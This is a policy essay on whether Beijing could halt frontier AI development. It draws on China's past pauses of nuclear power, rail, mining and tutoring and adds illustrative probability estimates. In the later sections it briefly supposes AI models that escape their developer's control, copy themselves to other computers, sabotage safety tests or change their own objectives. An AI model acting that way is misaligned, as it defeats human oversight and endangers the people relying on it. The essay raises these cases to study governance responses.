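| Position against rivals | None that the leaders valued | None | Some, and more since 2022 | High |
| Official careers | Helping miners became a risk | Officials gained by closing centres | Regulators gained by acting | Local officials compete to attract AI firms |

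The entries for AI are judgements about what China's leaders believe, and those beliefs can change. Their view of consumer platforms changed a lot in a few years. In 2020 they saw Alibaba mainly as a source of monopoly and financial risk, but it is now one of the country's main AI developers.

Being ahead of other countries does not make an industry strategic. China led the world in bitcoin mining, and its leaders gave up that lead because they saw no use for it.

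### AI in the current plans

The leadership's plans for AI are mostly about using it. According to Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" programme covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The latest Five-Year Plan also makes AI adoption one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian.

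Most of this could go ahead without another large training run. A factory that inspects parts with today's models could keep using them, though it would lose future improvements. So Beijing would lose less growth by halting frontier training than it expects to gain from AI as a whole. The science part of the programme is an exception, because it includes new foundation models for research and the automation of research itself.

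Local officials have more to lose from a halt to frontier AI than they had from the closure of bitcoin mines in 2021, which helped them to meet their energy targets. The north-eastern province of Liaoning aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, the Carnegie Endowment reports. A halt limited to frontier training might not stop Liaoning from reaching that target, but its officials would have to explain to investors why the central government had turned against part of the industry they were promoting.

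### How rules on AI tightened and loosened

The Carnegie Endowment divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods and attributes the changes to how confident the leadership was in Chinese technology and how well the economy was growing.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese technology | Growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
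| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | 2.3 per cent in 2020, 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Platform crackdown, strict rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1 per cent in 2022, 5.4 per cent in 2023 | Softer rules, national AI law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | More support, and tighter control of people and technology |

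In the second period, Chinese firms such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, a kind of AI that later mattered less, so many in the Party concluded that regulation would not hold the industry back. From March 2022 the CAC required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy", a phrase too vague to enforce. Then ChatGPT appeared, American export controls threatened the supply of chips, and protests broke out against the Covid lockdowns. A saying circulated in Party circles that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis.

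According to the Carnegie Endowment, growth and technological confidence moved together until 2025, so the leadership faced a difficult choice only when they separated. But its own account of the first period doesn't quite fit, because from 2017 to 2020 the economy grew steadily while the leaders thought China was behind in AI, and they chose to regulate little. This suggests that confidence in technology has influenced policy more than growth has. Events since 2025 suggest the same. The economy has been weak, yet provincial authorities reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors, some of the company's staff reportedly gave up their passports, and leading researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. But four periods are too few to settle the matter, and analysts infer the leaders' confidence partly from the policies it is supposed to explain.

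If China tightens supervision mainly when it feels confident, it is most likely to halt frontier AI when it feels ahead. But the rules of 2020 to 2022 governed what algorithms showed to users, and the controls since 2025 have kept skills and money where the state wants them. Even when control was tightest, the leadership did not try to stop companies from building more capable AI. A halt would therefore go further than the heaviest supervision in the cycle so far.

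### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down and that this would eventually require China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China and to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", and observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

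The foreign ministry's reply was more general. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, which all countries should promote together (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Qi's article, in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no American company would really slow down and said that each wanted the others to.

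These replies are weaker evidence about a halt than they seem, because Beijing was rejecting a proposal that would have widened the American lead. Almost any government in its position would have done the same. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted in The News International, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing has no interest in jeopardising after years of narrowing the gap. If he is right, Beijing would also reject an even-handed proposal.

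#### The security minister's six risks

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the finance portal 金融界, sets out the six risks he identified.

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks easier. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
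3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data to foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use their lead in chips and models to restrict the technology that others can obtain.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions strain the legal system, and the law is falling behind.
6. AI is changing warfare, and the side with better algorithms will hold the initiative.

None of the six headings concerns an AI system that escapes human control. Most are at least as much reasons to build Chinese AI as to restrain it. A country worried about American hacking models wants stronger models for its own defence, and one worried about leaks wants its citizens to use domestic products. The first risk comes closest to Tegmark's argument that Beijing will act to protect its power, but Chen fears that enemies will use AI against the Party, while Tegmark expects the danger to come from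 the AI itself or the company that controls it. The CAC can address Chen's worry with its existing content controls.

The rest of the essay supports this interpretation. In Cowhig's translation, Chen presents Xi's view that AI "must be treated as a strategic industry", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. Chen asked for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

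Other officials have moved closer to the concerns behind the slowdown calls. In the same month China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. The earlier editions did not bind companies and were guidance for people who write technical standards, so the framework is better evidence of what officials worry about than of what they would forbid.

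#### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and President Trump agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel in Washington in late September, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House said both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Xinhua report does not use. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

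Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he saw no conflict between this and the race for AI supremacy. Both sides probably accepted the agreement because it limits how their armed forces use AI without limiting how capable the AI becomes.

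Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If the new limits work, they will make it harder for a Chinese developer to evade a halt by training abroad. But they give Beijing another reason to see American talk of slowing down as part of an effort to hold China back.

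#### The Hong Kong forum

The fullest Chinese response came on 2 December, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Two days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had each published a new essay. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security, and Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work. If their accounts are accurate, Ma's prediction in September was wrong, though a six-week delay is a small concession.

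Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the leadership, was not persuaded and said that "development is paramount". But Faisal reports that he accepted limits on systems that can exceed their original design parameters and on systems that can change their own objectives without human involvement.

How much Gao conceded depends on when regulators would apply the limits. A developer may not know what a model can do until training ends. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that even the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set. If officials waited for proof that a system could alter its objectives, Gao's exception would let them restrict a finished model but not prevent its creation. If they banned work that might lead to such a system, the ban would cover much of the research on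 self-improving AI and come close to halting the most advanced part of the field. Gao seems to have meant something narrower than such a ban, since he also argued against restricting development because of one worry or another.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development, and proposed regulating AI like civil aviation. Aviation regulators can order halts, however. China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the aircraft's second fatal crash and before any other country's regulator. China lost little by this because the aircraft was American, but regulating AI like aviation could still allow a model to be stopped after an accident.

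Gao, Gong and Xue are advisers and academics who cannot commit the leadership to a policy. Still, no senior Chinese official has publicly endorsed a slowdown, and the ministries' statements are consistent with Gao's.

### Two strategic industries that China paused

In October 2010 the State Council named seven "strategic emerging industries", including new energy, which covered nuclear power, and high-end equipment, which covered trains. Within a year Beijing had stopped approving new nuclear power and railway projects. These pauses are a fairer test of the distinction between disfavoured and strategic industries than the crackdowns on mining or tutoring, because the leadership had declared the industries strategic before it acted.

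| | Nuclear power | High-speed rail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fukushima accident in Japan, 11 March 2011 | Train collision near Wenzhou, 23 July 2011 |
| State Council's order | 16 March 2011 | 10 August 2011 |
| What stopped | Approval of new reactors | Approval of new railway projects |
| What continued | 13 working reactors and most construction | Train services at lower speeds, and construction where money lasted |
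| Resumption | 24 October 2012, after 19 months | During 2012, with no formal end date |
| Lasting change | Stricter standards and a smaller target | Lower top speeds for several years |

#### Nuclear power after Fukushima

China was building more reactors than any other country when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant. It had begun work on ten in 2010. On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, Zhang Lijun, a vice-minister of environmental protection, said China would not change its determination to develop nuclear power. On 14 March the national legislature approved a Five-Year Plan that called for starting 40 GW of new nuclear capacity by 2015. Two days later the State Council, under Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals of nuclear projects, including those already in preparation, until the government had adopted a nuclear safety plan. It also ordered inspections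 of every working plant and every reactor under construction.

China did not start building any new reactors in 2011. Work continued on more than two dozen reactors already under construction, but the inspections delayed some approved projects that had not yet started construction, including an experimental reactor at Shidaowan in Shandong province.

The State Council adopted the safety plan on 24 October 2012 and let approvals resume, and construction of the next reactors began that November. The new policy required stricter safety standards and allowed no inland plants before 2016. It set a target of 58 GW in operation by 2020, although officials had talked of 70 GW or more before the accident. China reached only about 50 GW by then, and the inland projects were still on hold more than a decade after the pause began. Cheap coal power and construction delays also slowed the programme, so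 the accident doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

#### High-speed rail after Wenzhou

The rail pause followed a crash on 23 July 2011, when one train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Many Chinese accused the authorities of a cover-up after workers buried part of the wreckage at the site. On 10 August the State Council stopped approving new railway projects, ordered new safety assessments of approved projects that had not started, and lowered speeds on newly opened lines. In December the official inquiry blamed faulty signalling equipment and poor management, and named 54 people for punishment.

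But the railways were in trouble before the accident. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, had lost his post in February over corruption, his successor had announced lower speeds in April, and the ministry owed about 2 trillion yuan. When investors became wary of the ministry's bonds after the crash, builders ran out of money and stopped work on many lines the order did not cover. Railway investment fell from about 840 billion yuan in 2010 to about 590 billion in 2011.

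To support growth as the economy slowed in 2012, the government revived the high-speed rail programme and raised that year's rail budget in several steps, from about 500 billion yuan to about 630 billion. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometres an hour in September 2017. By the end of 2023 the country had about 45,000 kilometres of high-speed line, the longest network in the world.

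#### How far the two pauses carry over to AI

The two cases are evidence against the claim that China never stops a strategic industry. They also show that official assurances are a poor guide to what happens after a disaster, since Zhang Lijun's lasted four days. Outsiders can therefore treat the statements of Guo Jiakun and Gao Wen only as evidence of what Beijing will do as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

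However, China gave up unusually little by pausing. Coal plants could supply the electricity that the delayed reactors would have produced, and passengers could take slower trains. No rival country was going to overtake China decisively while it inspected its reactors, and several countries were rethinking nuclear power at the same time. The order covered civilian plants, and there is no sign that it affected the weapons programme. A single AI training run can produce a model with both civilian and military uses, so an AI halt would be harder to limit to civilian work.

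China also had different leaders in 2011, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, and it has put much more emphasis on technological rivalry under Xi.

A halt modelled on the nuclear pause would also miss the most urgent part of the problem, the training runs already under way. The State Council stopped new approvals but let builders finish the reactors they had begun, which was a sensible way to avoid waste because a reactor takes five years or more to build. Letting AI developers finish those runs would produce the models the halt was meant to prevent.

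### What could change the calculation

The argument that strategic value rules out a halt rests mainly on rivalry. If China stopped alone, it would fall behind the United States in a technology that Chen Yixin expects to decide who holds the initiative in war. It would also give up the gains from several years of investment when Washington was already restricting its access to chips. On this view, nuclear power and rail were strategic only in a weaker sense, because delaying them lost China money and prestige but did not weaken its military security. The strongest evidence for this view is that Chinese officials have discussed self-improving AI and threats to the political system and still rejected a slowdown.

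People who think Beijing could change course can accept all of this and still argue that a sufficiently frightening accident would raise *p* and *D* until they outweighed even a large *L*, as Fukushima did for nuclear power. A joint halt would also lower *L*, because China would lose much less ground to a rival that had also stopped. Su thinks the government's central control over infrastructure and commerce may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, whom The News International also quotes, doubts that either government is prepared for a real loss of control.

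Beijing's response to an AI disaster would depend largely on whether its leaders saw it as a shared danger or as a sign that a rival had moved ahead. Beijing checked its own reactors after Fukushima revealed a danger they might share, but eased its rules after ChatGPT showed that a rival was ahead. If an American model caused serious damage by escaping its developer's control, Chinese leaders might conclude that their own models could do the same, or that the Americans had built a powerful weapon carelessly and China needed one too. In his essay, Chen treats Mythos as evidence of what China's opponents can now do, which suggests that at least one senior official would lean towards the second conclusion.

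An accident may also be hard to recognise. Television showed the explosions at Fukushima, and the deaths at Wenzhou were obvious. A model that copied itself to other computers or sabotaged a safety test might leave evidence that only specialists could interpret, and its developer would have reasons to keep the incident quiet. Even if the incident became public, officials could blame a human attacker, a bug or foreign sabotage. Such ambiguity would make it easier for companies and local governments to argue against a halt.

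A threat to Party control would not necessarily lead to a halt either. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that chatbots have alarmed the leadership less than social media did partly because a chatbot's politically unacceptable answer reaches one user, while a post can reach millions. Autonomous agents, or a developer whose systems the state depended on, might worry the Party more. But the leadership could respond to an over-powerful company by taking control of it and continuing its work. It has already put state shareholders into Ant's businesses, and reportedly restricts the movements of some AI staff. Tegmark's argument leads to a halt only if the leaders decide that nobody, including the Party, could control the system.

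A halt after an accident would probably come quickly, apply to new projects and last until officials had written safety standards. Nuclear approvals took 19 months to resume. The length of an AI halt would depend on whether anyone could write a standard for showing that a frontier model is safe, and pressure to accept a weak one would grow each month that American companies kept training.

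## How much three cases can prove

Writers who use China's record in arguments about AI usually cite the tutoring or bitcoin ban, not the nuclear and rail pauses of 2011, because the bans were sudden and drastic. Choosing cases this way biases the evidence toward successes. As an invented example, suppose Beijing orders twenty industries to stop or shrink, and five do so quickly while fifteen do so slowly, partly or not at all. If writers remember four of the five successes and three of the other fifteen cases, 57 per cent of their examples will be successes, although the true rate is 25 per cent. Nobody seems to have counted the real cases.

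Three less dramatic campaigns, all under Xi, went differently.

| | Steel capacity | Developers' debt | Tutoring in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Cut 100 to 150 million tonnes of yearly capacity | Keep debt within three limits | Correct every centre that broke the rules |
| Time allowed | Five years, to 2020 | About three years, to the end of 2023 | Until the end of 2018 |
| Official result | 155 million tonnes cut in three years | Policy "basically ended", January 2026 | 94 per cent corrected by 24 December 2018 |
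| Wider result | Recorded capacity down 100 million tonnes, output up | Mass defaults and a housing slump | Tutoring "still overheated" in 2021 |

These three are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having gone badly. Adding them to the crackdowns shows how differently Beijing's orders can turn out, but it doesn't produce a success rate.

### Steel

In 2015 China could make 1,127 million tonnes of crude steel a year but made 804 million. The State Council ordered capacity cuts in February 2016. China met the five-year target for those cuts two years early, according to the national audit office (审计署) in its 2019 report to the legislature, *国务院关于2018年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告*.

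Kawabata and Yin (2020), in *Policies to Reduce Excess Capacity in the Chinese Iron and Steel Industry*, compared this claim with the official statistics. A cut of 155 million tonnes should have left 972 million tonnes of capacity, but the statistics bureau reported 1,027 million at the end of 2018. Kawabata and Yin attribute the difference of 55 million to smaller, mostly private mills that the authorities had not been tracking. Statisticians later raised their figure for 2017 output by 39 million tonnes, all of it at such mills.

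Recorded output rose to 928 million tonnes in 2018, although the industry ministry had expected no more than 800 million in 2020. By 2020 it was about 1.05 billion, according to Mysteel's *NBS* (2021). But part of the rise is a statistical illusion. Officials also closed about 140 million tonnes of illegal induction furnaces, small plants that melted scrap into poor-quality steel, and the statistics had never included their output. Kawabata and Yin cite an estimate of 88 million tonnes for 2015. Adding it gives

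804 + 88 = 892 million tonnes in 2015

so output grew by about 4 per cent in three years, and not by the 15 per cent that the official figures imply.

The campaign's real success was against induction furnaces. An inspector who found one making construction steel knew it was illegal. Ordinary furnaces were harder to police because whether one had to close often depended on a local quota. Qianxi, in the steel city of Tangshan, had no illegal equipment but still had to close 700,000 tonnes of capacity.

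Quotas also rewarded officials for closing whatever was easiest to close. Feng, in *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working*, reports a study for Greenpeace that found 72 per cent of the capacity cut in 2016 was already idle, while working capacity rose by more than 36 million tonnes. Bai, of the commodities consultancy CRU, objects that mills shut in 2015 and later reopened had been part of China's capacity all along. Bai's point about the definition is fair, but closing an idle mill does not reduce current output, however capacity is defined.

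Mills could also build new furnaces if they closed old ones. Officials rated a blast furnace by its volume, counting 1,000 cubic metres as a million tonnes a year, although skilled operators can get more out of the same furnace. A limit on AI training that counted chips would have the same weakness, because better methods get more out of each chip.

China's crude steel output did not fall back below a billion tonnes until 2025, when it was 960 million, according to Caixin Global's *China's crude steel output falls for second straight year* (2026). Reuters' *China Steel Output Hit 7-Year Low on Property Market Slump* (2026) attributes the fall to weak demand from builders. Beijing's campaign against property debt may therefore have reduced steel production more than its campaign against steel did.

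### Property debt

In August 2020 the housing ministry and the central bank told twelve large property developers to meet three conditions, soon known as the "three red lines". Liabilities, excluding advance payments from buyers, could not exceed 70 per cent of assets. Net debt could not exceed equity, and cash had to cover short-term debt. A developer that failed all three could take on no new debt, while one that met them all could increase its debt by 15 per cent a year. Regulators extended the rules to the rest of the industry in January 2021.

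The limits took effect quickly. Su, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Trade Credit Transmission of Financial Shocks*, found that developers who could no longer borrow paid their suppliers late. The developers' unpaid bills grew by more than five times as much as their short-term bank loans shrank, and the suppliers' sales suffered for over three years. Evergrande, which owed about 2.4 trillion yuan, was in default by December 2021, sixteen months after the August 2020 meeting. Housing starts later fell to more than 60 per cent below their 2021 peak.

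In the researchers' model, the squeeze cut GDP by 4.7 per cent at its worst point. That may overstate the policy's own effect, because the model is set to reproduce the whole fall in bank lending to developers between 2019 and 2022, and banks had other reasons to be cautious.

Beijing then suspended the borrowing limits to keep the housing slump from slowing growth further, according to Huang's *Why China's housing policies have failed* (2023). Some developers stopped submitting their figures around 2023, according to Bloomberg's *China developers ceased reporting 'Three Red Lines' for years*. In January 2026 a newspaper run by the housing ministry reported that the policy had basically ended (The Star, *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge*, 2026). Risky developers must still report their debts, according to MNI's *China's Property Market To Continue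 Decline Over 2026*.

Liu Shui, a property analyst, told Bloomberg that the policy had reached its target because many aggressive developers had defaulted. He has a point if the aim was to end reckless borrowing. But officials had also feared that a crash would hurt the economy, and their limits helped to cause one.

China's leadership kept the tutoring ban through record youth unemployment, but it abandoned its limits on property developers' debt when the damage reached suppliers, home buyers and local governments that depended on land sales. It might also abandon a halt to AI if the economic damage spread that widely.

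### The first tutoring campaign

The 2018 tutoring campaign looked like a success at the time. Inspectors examined 401,050 centres and found problems at 272,842. By the end of November, 211,225 of these had corrected them, according to Xinhua's *China tightens regulation of after-school institutions* (2018). By 24 December the number was 256,691, according to China Daily's *China tightens regulation over after-school institutions* (2018). Almost 1,900 centres a day corrected their problems as the deadline approached, so many of the corrections must have been minor or existed only on paper.

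In July 2021 the education ministry conceded that tutoring was still overheated and that it had not fundamentally solved the problem of centres teaching ahead of the school syllabus, according to 重庆科技报 (2021), a Chongqing newspaper. The campaign may still have had some effect, since the Peking University survey found a sharp fall in academic tutoring between 2017 and 2019. But officials could not have judged the size of that effect from the count of corrected centres.

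### What a halt to AI would have to achieve

In all three campaigns, officials measured something easier to count than what they wanted to change. They tracked steel capacity to curb overproduction, and the number of tutoring centres corrected to relieve exhausted children. After the 2021 tutoring ban, the number of registered centres likewise fell much further than the share of pupils taking lessons. An AI halt could produce equally impressive figures for cancelled projects while the remaining developers went on building more capable models.

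Officials also had time to discover their mistakes. The steel campaign began in February 2016. In November 2019, after some mills had reported running above full capacity, three central agencies told provinces to count their furnaces again. The delay did little harm because surplus furnaces could still be closed later. An AI developer that went unnoticed for almost four years could complete several training runs, and officials could not reliably recover every copy of the models.

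The leftover activity matters more in AI as well. If a fifth of China's former bitcoin mining continues, the country still saves most of the electricity, and the harm is roughly proportional to what remains. One hidden frontier project could defeat the purpose of an AI halt if the aim is to keep anyone from building a dangerous system. Suppose ten organisations could run such a project and each obeys with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is

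0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so compliance that would be excellent in steel or tutoring leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one carries on. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a hidden project would struggle to buy chips, hire staff and earn money. A government that wanted only to slow AI down could also tolerate one.

Xi was the decision-maker in all three cases. The moves against Ant, mining and tutoring came within nine months of one another, and the leadership endorsed the action on mining and the tutoring policy on the same day, so the cases are closer to one observation than to three. The steel and property campaigns were also Xi's but turned out quite differently, so the results must have depended on more than his authority. But comparing his campaigns can't show what another leader would do, or what Xi would do if he came to fear AI. None of these orders has yet been tested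 by a change of leader, which a halt meant to last decades would have to survive.

### Whether capacity is enough

Someone who thinks China could halt AI can accept all of this and reply that one example is enough to prove capacity. A weightlifter who has lifted 150 kilos has shown that he can, however many other times he failed or didn't try. On this view the steel campaign is irrelevant, because the mining and tutoring bans already prove that Beijing can close an industry.

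The crackdowns disprove the claim that no government could close a profitable industry. They show that Beijing can make known companies stop within weeks or months, often under rules it already has, and can keep a formal ban in place for more than five years. Few governments could match that. But the crackdowns are weak evidence of whether Beijing could find hidden work, which is a different task from closing a licensed company. The steel campaign is relevant to that task, because Beijing lost track of 55 million tonnes of capacity even though a steelworks is about as conspicuous as an AI data centre. With AI, though, officials would have perhaps ten organisations to watch, rather than thousands of mills.

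Beijing may also never have wanted less steel very much. Demand turned out far stronger than planners had forecast, and Kawabata and Yin think this gave mills their reason to evade the cuts. But if every success is treated as proof of capacity and every failure as lack of will, no outcome could disprove the argument. A fairer test compares cases in which the will was similar. The induction furnaces come close, since officials closed them in the same years and as part of the same drive, but more thoroughly than they cut ordinary capacity. Part of the difference seems to be that inspectors could recognise the banned equipment more easily. Local officials may also have valued the ordinary mills more.

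### An illustrative calculation

A lasting halt needs the leadership to want it, to see whether developers obey, and to keep the order in force. Let *W* be the chance that the leadership orders a halt, *S* the chance that it could then see well enough to enforce it, and *P* the chance that it would then persist for as long as necessary. If its power over known sites is certain, the chance of a lasting halt is

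*W* × *S* × *P*

The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from any evidence about China.

| Each of the three | Chance of a lasting halt | Chance once Beijing has ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 73 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 34 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 13 per cent | 25 per cent |

Someone who thinks each condition is 70 per cent likely should still expect a lasting halt to fail about two times in three. The last column leaves out *W*, so it covers only whether Beijing could keep AI halted if it chose to.

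*P* also depends on the length of the period. If the leadership has a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the order each year, the order has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years and a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten.

Multiplying three separate guesses treats the conditions as independent, which they are not. A frightening accident would make the leadership more willing to halt AI, but it would also make officials search harder and make the order easier to sustain. Suppose there is an even chance of such an accident, and that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding after one and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Each then has an average chance of 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 13 per cent. The correct figure is

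(0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.37

or almost three times as much.

The conditions can also work against one another. A strict order gives developers more reason to hide their work, which lowers *S*. A halt in China alone would let American companies move further ahead, so the better it worked, the stronger the pressure to end it.

The chance that all three conditions hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, however they are related. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that the leadership would order a halt, the chance of a lasting halt could not exceed 10 per cent, even with perfect inspection and unlimited patience. Beijing rejected a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, so its willingness to order a halt looks like the least likely of the three.
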